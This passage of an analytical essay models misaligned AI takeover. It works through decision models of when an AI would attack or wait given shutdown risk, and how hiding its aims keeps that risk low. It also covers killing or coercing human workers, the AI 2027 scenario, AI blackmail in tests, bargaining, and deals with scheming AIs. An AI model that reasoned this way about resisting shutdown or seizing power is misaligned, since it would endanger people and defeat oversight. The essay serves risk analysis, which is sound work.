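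Another commenter on Hutchinson's article, Linch, also finds a death rate of around 35 per cent implausible and thinks a rate under 5 or over 95 per cent is more likely. Greenblatt's 35 per cent is an average, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. He would get the same number if nearly everyone died in about a third of the cases and hardly anyone died in the rest.

Most of the gap between 89 per cent and 50 per cent may come from different definitions of takeover. Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive or only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. If only the first two outcomes count as takeovers, and about half of people die in the second, the expected share of people killed given takeover is (29 + 4) / 37,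 which gives his 89 per cent. Greenblatt would also count cases where AIs seize all power but kill almost nobody. If those cases made up 20 of Levin's 63 percentage points, the expected share would fall to 58 per cent, even though his forecast of how many people die would be the same.

MacAskill estimates a more than 50 per cent chance, and maybe 80 per cent or more, that the human species continues past 2100 if AI disempowers humanity. He includes gentler outcomes than Greenblatt does, since he thinks that in most such cases people would feel fairly content with the arrangement. The species could also survive a takeover that killed billions. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise predicts that people would survive without control of their future, because AIs could provide for them with few resources. It places the remaining danger of mass death in the transition.

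| Estimate | What it assumes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, earlier comment | Misaligned AI takeover | 50% chance that over 99% of people die, including a 33% chance of extinction |
| Greenblatt, edit to that comment | The same | 40% chance that over half die, 20% chance that over 99% die |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned AIs seize effectively all power | About 50% of people on average, 25% chance of extinction |
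| Levin, 2026 | Takeover, apparently only if over 1% of people die | 89% of people on average |
| MacAskill, 2026 | AI disempowers humanity | Perhaps 20% chance or less that the species ends by 2100 |

The table also shows how much one person's estimates can change. In his later comment on the notes, Greenblatt became more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills over half of people to perhaps 35 per cent, and the chance that it causes something close to extinction to perhaps 25 per cent. He gave no new total, but with 25 per cent in place of 15, the three causes add up to about a third, which matches his earliest estimate of extinction. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

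## Whether a rogue AI would strike early or wait

Greenblatt's estimates assume that misaligned AIs have already seized power. Before seizing power, an AI would have to decide whether and when to attack. Waiting might improve its chances, but people could shut it down or replace it with a newer model in the meantime. The timing also affects who would survive, because an AI that attacked soon would still need human workers to keep its machines running.

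### The value of attacking and of cooperating

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) compares the total reward an AI can expect if it attacks with the total it can expect if it never does. The AI receives a reward *r* in every time step that it runs. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which works like Thompson's δ and is close to 1 for a patient AI. As long as people stay in control, they have a probability *p* of permanently shutting the AI down in each step. Seizing control removes this risk, but it takes one step and the AI loses a further amount *C*, such as equipment destroyed in the fighting.

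If the AI never attacks, its expected reward, discounted to the present, is

*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

If it attacks at once, it gets

γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With *r* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and attacking is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI attacks if it would lose less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward in the fight. The 1 per cent shutdown risk roughly halves the value of this AI's future, which would be worth 100 with no risk.

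An impatient AI has less reason to attack because it puts less value on the future reward it would lose if it were shut down. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, the AI would give up at most 3.74 steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. With γ = 0.5, it would not attack even if it lost nothing in the fight and people had a 50 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step. Patience therefore makes the AI more dangerous, whereas it made Thompson's ruler gentler.

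Saklakov's AI is misaligned in the sense that nothing in its goal counts against harming or disempowering people. An AI with strong enough scruples would have a very large *C* and would never attack. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for catastrophe have not ruled out this possibility.

### When an attack can fail

Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. He acknowledges in a footnote that waiting could be better for the AI if its chances of success improved with time, but the model does not include this possibility. The calculations from here on extend the model and are not Saklakov's.

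Suppose a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing and the AI loses nothing else by fighting (*C* = 0). With γ still at 0.99, an attack is worth 99 times its chance of success.

| Chance of shutdown in each step | Value of never attacking | Chance of success the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.25 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% |

An AI that thinks it is fairly safe will attack only if it is very likely to succeed, while one that expects to lose everything at the next step will attack even if its chance of success is very low. These figures assume that a takeover would not increase the AI's reward. If control of the world multiplied its reward by ten, the chance of success it needs at a 1 per cent risk of shutdown would fall from 51 to 5 per cent.

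The AI can also attack later. Suppose its chance of success is 60 per cent now and rises by three percentage points a step, reaching 90 per cent after ten steps. An attack now is worth about 59. If the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, waiting ten steps and then attacking is worth about 82, so the AI waits. If the risk is 20 per cent per step, the AI has only an 11 per cent chance of still running after ten steps, so waiting is worth only about 13 and the AI attacks at once.

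As a rule of thumb, the AI gains by waiting another step as long as its chance of success grows by a larger proportion than it expects to lose from shutdown and delay. A rise from 60 to 63 per cent is a proportional gain of 5 per cent, which outweighs a loss of about 2 per cent to shutdown and discounting but not a loss of 21 per cent. When the loss is between these two levels, the AI waits for a while and then attacks before its chance of success peaks. For example, it attacks after two steps if the risk of shutdown is 5 per cent.

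Reducing the risk that the AI will be shut down can make people less safe. At a 20 per cent risk, the AI in this example attacks immediately and wins with a probability of 60 per cent. At 1 per cent, it waits, and people eventually lose control with a probability of about 81 per cent. The stricter oversight provokes an immediate attack but makes people safer overall. At 0.1 per cent, the AI never attacks, because it would need a 92 per cent chance of winning and can reach only 90 per cent. This result depends on the AI gaining nothing from control except its own safety. If control were worth ten times as much to it, the AI would wait and then attack even at 0.1 per cent.

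### Killing the people who run the power plants

Saklakov assumes that the AI keeps earning as before after a successful attack. This is unrealistic if the attack kills everyone, because nobody would be left to do the constant repairs that power plants need. The chips that AIs run on also last only about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in engineers' minds. AI Impacts describes killing everyone too soon as a form of murder-suicide. The Sociable, summarising a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, lists the ability to survive without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to be a true extinction threat.

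Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposes a strict test of self-sufficiency in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The test is whether AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To pass, they would need robots that could maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct new buildings to house the chips. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. If power plants still relied on people for physical work, even a very capable AI might fail to build replacement robots before the grid went down.

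An AI could try to learn these skills after killing everyone, but its future would then depend on abilities it had never tested. AI Impacts argues that practising beforehand would expose it, since people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its aims. But a misaligned AI would not need to practise in secret if people wanted AIs to run chip factories. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their work as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper.

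A reader of the AI Impacts post also complained that it overstated the difficulties by missing obvious ways around them. For example, because chips last, an AI with a large stock of them might have several years to learn how to make more. It would need electricity from the first day, though, so the power grid limits it more than chip-making does.

Bare survival would still be a poor outcome for an AI that wants resources. In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three levels of automation. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep a sector running without people, and output collapses. At "parity", removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because working with them would take more effort than their help was worth. Mohseni's θ, the share of its output that an AI could keep without people, is barely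 above 0 at adequacy and reaches 1 by supremacy.

Suppose an AI would keep half of its output after killing everyone. In the extended model, at a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, even an attack certain to succeed would be worth only 49.5, slightly less than cooperating. An AI that has just become self-sufficient therefore has a strong reason to keep waiting. That reason is weaker if its industry would regrow quickly. An AI left with a tenth of its output would recover in a little over three years if its industry doubled every year, and a patient AI that feared shutdown might accept that delay.

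An AI would need to be self-sufficient only if its attack would kill nearly everyone. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. The AIs might manipulate or coerce some of those people into building whatever they lacked. Until it was self-sufficient, an AI that understood its position would therefore have more reason to disempower people than to exterminate them, although it might still kill a great many whose work it did not need.

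### How soon AIs could manage without people

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is much too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

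Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that poor software is the main reason today's humanoid robots are not very useful, and AI progress could fix that quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially the hands, and breaks down too often. He gives the example of a company whose delivery robots already worked well when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also expects firms to prefer cheap specialised machines that do 99 per cent of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest. The economy would then be far more productive but would still depend on people.

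Cotra replies that AIs could also train on the rare tasks where profitable, and that more intelligent systems would work out unfamiliar ones by trial and error. A superintelligence might also do without humanoid robots by inventing small self-replicating machines modelled on living things. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

Manufacturing would put some limit on how soon robots could replace the people AIs depend on. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand became enormous at the end of 2027, they think that three years later production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. Even at 10 million robots a year, replacing them one for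 one would take several years, though fewer robots might be enough because they could work longer hours. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots, so a superintelligence might expand production faster.

Greenblatt's forecasts suggest how long an AI might be very capable but still dependent on humans. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, about double his earlier figure. A summary of the post, *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, puts his median date for parity in AI research in early 2031, and for parity in both the physical production of AI and armed conflict in late 2034, three or four years later. Parity requires more than bare survival, so his median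 for self-sufficiency is presumably somewhat earlier than 2034.

The number of people an AI needs may matter more than the date when it needs none. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through willing workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts that a few thousand workers would be enough, because the work is spread out. If a vital mine is in Chile, someone has to be there. But Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of coerced people or willing defectors. Everyone else would then lose the protection of being needed.

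### Reasons to strike early

Accounts of AI takeover tend to follow one of two patterns. In a late takeover, an AI hides its aims while it works its way into the economy, government and armed forces, and strikes only when people can no longer resist. In an early "blitz", a system that is superhuman in some ways but weak at long-term strategy tries to seize control during development or soon afterwards. It has no industry of its own, so it has to exploit existing systems and extort help from people.

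The philosopher Toby Ord has given a strong reason to expect an early strike. An AI that knows its developer will replace it within months cannot wait until victory is certain, and may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. If each step in the extended model is a month and the AI expects to last about a year, its risk of being replaced is roughly 8 per cent per month, and it would attack with an 11 per cent chance of success. An AI in commercial use may have much less time than a human conspirator.

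Replacement matters less to an AI whose successor would share its goals. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's warning that a model that was scheming while it designed the next one could preserve its objectives in its successor. Suppose the AI in the example thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its goals will survive each time its developer replaces it. The chance of losing its goals in any month is then less than 1 per cent, and the chance of success it needs to justify attacking now rises from 11 to about 55 per cent. It can therefore leave the attack to a stronger successor, which is good for people in the short run but bad for them later.

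Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) argues that most early AIs probably could not rely on a successor to advance their goals. An AI that cares about its own welfare gains nothing from a successor that cares about the successor's welfare instead. An AI that tries to pass on its goals has to solve the alignment problem its developers failed to solve, in secret and with less feedback. A later AI might reward it for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms in advance.

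Even so, the AI in Redwood's opening story never attempts a takeover. It has no reasonable chance against the company, let alone humanity, so it settles for occasional sabotage of safety research. Under the extended model, an AI that expects to lose everything soon should attempt a takeover even at poor odds. The story makes sense if the AI still has something to lose. A failed attack would put its developers on guard and could ruin the prospects of a successor with similar goals. It could also cost the AI a chance at a deal with its developers. If the AI has none of these things to lose, Ord's argument is stronger.

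An AI may also lack the means to strike early. In an interview with Ord for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin considered what would happen if developers got superhuman performance mainly by letting models compute for longer on each task. The first such AI might need so much computing power that the world couldn't run enough copies to stage a rebellion, and the AI would probably realise this. Its chances would improve as computing became cheaper, so it would have a reason to wait if it expected to still exist by then.

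Fear of detection can instead favor an early strike. If an AI learns that researchers are about to expose its aims, its risk of shutdown rises, and an attack that was previously too risky may become worthwhile. Saklakov describes a similar spiral in which an AI and the people in charge of it both know that the AI would lose nothing by attacking. The people then have a reason to shut it down first, and the AI has a reason to act before they do. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible in that case. But this result requires each side to know what the other stands to gain. People cannot read an AI's incentives that well, so a misaligned AI that hides its aims can keep its risk of shutdown low and wait.

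Rival AIs could make waiting dangerous even if people suspected nothing. Within a year, another company's system might overtake the leading AI or seize power first. The leading AI's chance of success might therefore fall over time, in which case it would do best to attack immediately. Governments face the same pressure in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. Rivals could avoid the race by agreeing to share power, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

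An AI may also misjudge its chances. At a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, an AI with a 5 per cent chance of success should wait, but it will attack if it believes its chance is 55 per cent. When many AIs could attack, the first to do so is likely to be one of the most overconfident. Early attacks may therefore fail more often than the attackers expect, and would give people a warning. An AI's dependence on people also protects them less if the AI misjudges that dependence. An AI that wrongly thought it could run the power grid without people might kill everyone and then stop working when the grid failed.

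### An AI that waits and then kills

AI 2027, a fictional scenario written as a forecast, describes a late takeover. In its "race" ending, an American AI called Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It therefore mostly follows the rules, makes itself indispensable to officials and acts nefariously only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. China's leading AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against people.

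Both governments, encouraged by their AIs, build special economic zones full of automated factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs persuade their governments to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it inherits the aims of the two misaligned AIs and has no rival.

Consensus-1 "waits unusually long (by human standards)" before it betrays anyone, because more power makes success more certain. While it waits, people get cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income, and their trust grows with each week that passes without treachery. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of room and expands around people for about three months, until the AI finds them too much of an impediment and kills them all. It keeps scans of their brains for study or possible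 revival.

By then people are no threat. They could not shut Consensus-1 down, and most would not try. The delay had kept them alive for about two and a half years after the AI could first have attempted a coup, but it gave the AI no reason to spare them. During that time, nobody could have told from the AI's behaviour whether it was aligned, was a ruler of Thompson's kind that meant to keep its subjects, or was waiting for enough robots. In the AI 2027 summary, the AI kills everyone only after it has built enough robots.

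The scenario illustrates how waiting could end in killing, but is not evidence that waiting would do so. It has robots being built at a rate of a million a month in 2028, which is more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids even at the end of 2030. However, the scenario includes other kinds of robot and has superintelligences in charge of a wartime mobilisation. It gives good reasons for an AI to delay an attack until it is self-sufficient, but largely assumes that the AI would then prefer killing people to moving them into shelters. The AI stores brain scans, so it sees some value in people, and Greenblatt estimates that moving them would take a tiny fraction of its resources.

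### What waiting costs a human attacker

Someone who wants everyone dead gains nothing from a year in which everyone lives, so in Saklakov's terms their *r* is zero. Never attacking is therefore worth nothing to them, and they would prefer an attack with even a tiny chance of success.

Such a person might still delay. Suppose their chance of success would grow from 1 to 2 per cent over ten years, and that each year there is a 5 per cent risk that they die, change their mind or go to prison. Waiting ten years then gives them about a 1.2 per cent chance, slightly better than acting now. For a promortalist like Bartkus, though, every year of delay also adds a year of suffering for every living thing, which makes *r* negative and gives him a reason to hurry. Even so, a consistent negative utilitarian should wait for a method that leaves no survivors to suffer.

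Waiting also has ordinary drawbacks for human attackers. They grow old, their friends talk, and the police recruit informants, as they did with RISE. Human attackers cannot copy themselves or design a successor with the same aims, so they can only try to persuade someone else to adopt those aims. Many also act in anger, without considering whether they would have a better chance later.

Dependence on other people's work does not restrain an attacker who is ready to die. An AI that wants to keep running needs someone to repair the power plants after its attack, but a suicidal person does not. Even Schwandner, who wanted a few couples to survive, needed only a habitable planet, and could have been satisfied with one that had no chip industry and no running AI.

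## Whether threats and bargains would take the place of killing

An AI that still needs people to repair its power plants would harm itself by killing them all, but it could threaten them or offer them something in return for what it wants. "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), explains what threats can achieve that force cannot. His account also shows why threats are of little use to someone who wants everyone dead.

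### Taking and hurting

Schelling calls it brute force when an army is strong enough to seize land without needing to know what the inhabitants want. Hurting people gains the attacker nothing directly, so unless it is done for sport or revenge, its only purpose is to make someone behave differently. In his example, hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the killing might have looked much the same in both cases.

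Brute force can achieve only what requires no help from the victim. Blows can disable a man, but to make him walk to jail, his captor needs a hold that hurts until he complies. An AI without robots likewise cannot get chips out of a factory by killing the engineers. Coercion is therefore most useful to an AI before it is self-sufficient, when killing everyone is least useful. In Schelling's account, Genghis Khan killed defeated peoples early in his career because he thought they would always be a danger, which is how Soares expects an AI to think about clever antagonists. Later the Khan found captives more valuable alive and marched them ahead of his army, where they would be the first victims of any resistance.

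A threat works only if the victim knows what the threatener wants and believes that he will be harmed if he refuses and spared if he complies. As Schelling puts it, "The prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice." The two sides' interests also cannot be completely opposed, because the victim must be able to do something that the threatener would prefer to the victim's pain.

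Someone who wants everyone dead has nothing to demand except help with the killing, such as money or equipment. Anyone who knew their motive would realise that meeting the demand would bring the attack closer, so the attacker would have to pose as an ordinary extortionist. An AI that wants resources could demand many things, though its threats have other weaknesses.

| What a threat needs | A person known to want everyone dead | An AI that needs human workers | A self-sufficient AI |
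|---|---|---|---|
| A demand people could accept | None | Labour, electricity, chips, protection from shutdown | Mainly that people stay out of its way |
| Believable willingness to do the harm | Strong | Weak for killing everyone, stronger for limited harm | Strong |
| Believable promise to stop | None | Fairly strong while it needs people | Weak if killing them would gain it anything |

As an AI becomes less dependent on people, they have more reason to believe its threat to kill them and less reason to believe its promise to spare them. An AI that still depends on people would destroy itself by killing everyone, so its threat is harder to believe. Still, Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, that a threat can work however much carrying it out would hurt the threatener, as long as the other side believes it. An AI might try to convince people by rewriting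 its goals to value retaliation for its own sake, in the way Shulman describes. But people would have to be able to read the new goals, which they cannot yet do reliably.

### A threat gives the AI away

An AI that attacks by surprise can hide its aims until the attack begins, but one that makes a threat has to reveal what it wants, that it is misaligned, and that it has some means of doing harm. People can then try to shut it down, look for its copies and prepare defences.

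A public threat makes sense mainly for an AI that could not just take what it wants but could survive exposure, perhaps because its copies are out of its developer's reach. A weaker AI would lose by revealing itself, and a much stronger one would have little need to make threats. Private blackmail is easier because the victim also has a reason to keep quiet. Chatbots have tried it in Anthropic's tests.

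In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman describes a public threat on a much larger scale. He says an AI with biological weapons that could kill most people would be "playing at the level of the superpowers", with the same kind of mutually assured destruction. The obvious demand would be that nobody attack the AI while it grew stronger. Governments could comply by doing nothing, so this would be much easier to accept than an order to hand over their power stations.

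Shulman also expects an AI to offer technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. A government that refused would face both the AI's weapons and a better-equipped neighbour. A government that expected its rivals to accept would have a reason to accept first, even though all of them might be safer if they refused together.

An AI could disempower people in this way without killing many of them. Schelling's comparison is Denmark, where violence made people submit even though the Second World War left the country almost unharmed by European standards. But people may not believe a threat until they have seen some of the harm. Schelling thinks the American army's shelling of the port of Vera Cruz in 1847 showed the Mexican government what could happen to Mexico City. An AI that nobody took seriously might kill a great many people to show what it could do, so coercion is a substitute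 for omnicide but may still involve mass killing.

### Why both sides could prefer a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states ever fight. War wastes lives and wealth, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to conflict between people and AIs.

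Suppose an AI and humanity are fighting over something worth 100, such as control of the world's energy and computing power. The AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The AI can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and people can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. The width of this range, 20, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

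People won't necessarily get a good deal in this model. They can get at most what they would expect to win in a war plus what the AI would lose in the fighting, here 40 + 10 = 50. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 1 in the fighting, they could get at most 2. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, because the model doesn't apply when one side is far more powerful, as people are compared with ants.

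The model also assumes that the AI gains nothing from the damage itself. Suppose it valued each point of damage to people as much as two points of the prize. War would then be worth 60 − 10 + 20 = 70 to the AI, and no split would leave both sides better off than fighting. A partly terminal motive can therefore rule out a bargain even for an AI that also wants resources.

Some prizes are hard to split, such as final authority over what happens to the Earth. A lottery can solve this in principle. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes an example in which two countries trust the same war simulator and let a single run decide who gets the whole territory. In the example above, the AI would have a 60 per cent chance of taking everything, and each side would avoid the loss of 10 that it would suffer in a real war. But the loser would have to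 hand over a prize that it could still fight for.

### A promise the AI would outgrow

The AI's chance of winning may not stay at 60 per cent. The table shows what happens if it rises to 95 per cent while the other figures stay the same.

| | AI wins with 60% chance | AI wins with 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected result from war | 50 | 85 |
| People's expected result from war | 30 | −5 |
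| Most that people could get from a settlement | 50 | 15 |

If people wait, they will get at most 15 from a later settlement, while fighting now would give them 30 on average. The AI would be willing to promise them 35 permanently, since keeping 65 is better for it than the 50 it can expect from war today. But once it had grown stronger, it could expect 85 from fighting and would no longer accept 65. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack before the AI grows stronger. If the AI expects them to attack, it has a reason to strike first.

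This is the commitment problem, and it can arise even when neither side is mistaken or malicious. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

The AI can sometimes solve the problem by giving people a larger share in advance. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year for two years, the winner of a war keeps both years' yield, and the AI's chance of victory rises to 95 per cent in the second year. War in the first year gives people 40 per cent of 200, minus 10, which is 70. They can get at most 15 from a deal in the second year, so they need 55 in the first. This deal is still better for the AI than immediate war, because it would get 45 in the first year and 85 in the second, a total of 130, compared with 110 from war.

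If ten years follow the shift in power instead of one, fighting at the start is worth 430 to people. Under peace they can get at most 100 in the first year and 60 over all the later years, so the AI cannot offer them enough in advance to make peace better for them than fighting. The problem gets worse as the period after the shift gets longer, and for an AI that never ages, that period could be very long.

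Whether bargaining can prevent war also depends on how quickly power shifts. Goldstein reports a later argument by Fearon that rational parties may be able to keep avoiding war if power shifts continuously, because they can adjust the terms as they go. Goldstein worries that AI progress will come in jumps, either because new abilities appear suddenly or because AIs speed up AI development. Gradual progress would be only partly reassuring, because people might keep the peace at every step and still bargain away nearly everything by the end.

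Some concessions would shift the balance of power. If the AI accepted people's demand for an off switch, it would be weaker in every later negotiation. Letting it improve itself a little would make it stronger. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it a military advantage in the next dispute.

People would start a preventive war only against an AI they knew to be misaligned, so an AI that hid its aims could avoid both the war and the bargaining.

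### Misjudging the odds

Even if power were stable, the two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its own chance at 60 per cent, while people put theirs at 80 per cent because they expect to be able to shut it down. If each side would accept 10 less than this to avoid a fight, the AI wants at least 50 and people want at least 70, but there is only 100 to share. In this example, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 120 per cent.

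Goldstein gives several reasons to expect larger disagreements than in wars between states. Developers measure AIs with tests such as multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Neither side has an earlier war of this kind to learn from. The fighting might be over information and computer networks, and weapons that work on people might do nothing to software. People also know little about how an AI would pursue its goals.

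Humans and an AI could make a deal without knowing who would win a conflict, provided they agreed on the odds. Goldstein thinks they might disagree, because AIs and people may analyse evidence differently and some people will refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent. A side that is certain of victory will accept little less than everything it wants. Each side could also gain by bluffing, and bluffs are harder to detect when nobody can measure the AI's strength. The AI could demonstrate its abilities, but that might help people defend against them.

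If war did break out, both sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights without limits while the other holds back gets 0.3, and the other gets nothing. With these figures, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

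Human enemies have sometimes restrained their wars by observing conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of these limits depend on symmetry, since each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities. People would then have little to offer in return for the safety of their civilians. A war that began over computing power could therefore kill far more people than the AI needed to kill to win.

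### What AI models did in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI models use threats. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-player games as the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

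On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The options were described in words, without numbers to rank them.

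At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option and the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum.

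Threats usually failed. Payne counted 285 explicit statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent did something less aggressive on the next turn in 27 per cent of cases, and kept going or escalated in the rest. Tactical nuclear use was even less effective, with opponents backing down between 14 and 18 per cent of the time, depending on which of Payne's counts is used. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened only 45 times.

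These results don't support the idea that AIs would settle disputes by threatening each other and then giving way, but the rules of the game explain much of what happened. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead in territory won. Players were told in the scenarios that weakness would lead allies to defect or encourage other challengers, and in one scenario that survival required decisive nuclear action. A player could withdraw or propose a ceasefire, but the two could not sign an agreement to divide the territory, which in Fearon's terms is the deal that would have let them avoid the fight.

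The 27 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents backed down when nobody had threatened them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, and it often did less than it had threatened. Claude was more willing to escalate, but its threats worked only slightly better, at 29 per cent.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This fits the argument that an AI with little left to lose will take risks it would otherwise avoid. However, the deadline games also had different scenarios from the open-ended ones, including some about national survival, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

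The models were playing characters, one of whom the instructions described as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. The game had no real casualties, and the models had been trained on the history of Cold War strategy. A model may launch missiles in such a game because that fits the story. The experiment shows that these models could plan deceptions and exploit an opponent's expectations, but it gives little evidence about whether an AI pursuing its own goals would threaten people or give in to them. Payne also says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently.

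The random accidents may be the most useful part of the design for thinking about extortion, because an AI that threatened a catastrophe it did not want to cause could still cause one by mistake. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and only the side responsible knew that its move was unintended.

### Legal rights for AIs

If a misaligned AI wants power or resources only as a means, people might be able to make peace more useful to it than war. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. The aim is to protect people, whether or not AIs deserve such rights for their own sake.

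They start from a game in which people and an AI each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, though both would prefer peace.

Property and contract rights would let the two sides trade, at first in many small exchanges, and each exchange would make peace more valuable. In this game, attacking a peaceful opponent would remain worthwhile unless trade added more than 2,000 to each side's result from peace. Even then, peace would be possible but not guaranteed, because each side would still want to attack if it expected the other to. If trade raised the value of peace to 5,500, for example, a side should hold back only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to hold back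 too.

Rights would also make it easier for people and AIs to start with agreements small enough that breaking one would not ruin the other side. If people pay an AI for a week's work and the AI does it, each side learns something about whether the other keeps its word. A single large treaty would not let them build up this experience.

The main objection is that the gains from trade may not last. Mohseni's model implies that an AI that needs people less has less to gain from trading with them. In the game above, attacking becomes the better choice again once trade adds less than 2,000. Property rights could even make this happen sooner, because an AI that can earn money can buy computing power and robots. Carrying out the agreement would then shift the balance of power, as it would with an agreement over the Golan Heights.

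AIs would also know that the rights depend on human courts. People could take the rights away while people were still stronger than AIs, and AIs could ignore the courts after that. The proposal could still be useful, because a few years of peaceful trade could give people time to work on alignment. But rights are a better safeguard while AIs depend on people than afterwards.

Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict could have recognisable borders. He borrows another idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which is to publish "price lists" that match each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if the AI destroyed that city. Both ideas would give people something to threaten, but they would work only if the AI depended on those machines, and an AI with copies elsewhere might not.

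### Deals with early misaligned AIs

Humans could instead make a deal with a particular AI that is too weak to expect much from rebellion. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose offering such an AI a reward for admitting that it is misaligned or for doing honest work on safety. The reward might be a share of resources that the AI would receive later and could use for its own goals.

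Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of taking over and will otherwise lose everything. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it should accept any guaranteed offer worth more than 2 per cent of what a takeover would bring. An AI with a more limited goal might accept far less. People could gain from either deal, since they would avoid the risk of a takeover and might learn how the AI became misaligned.

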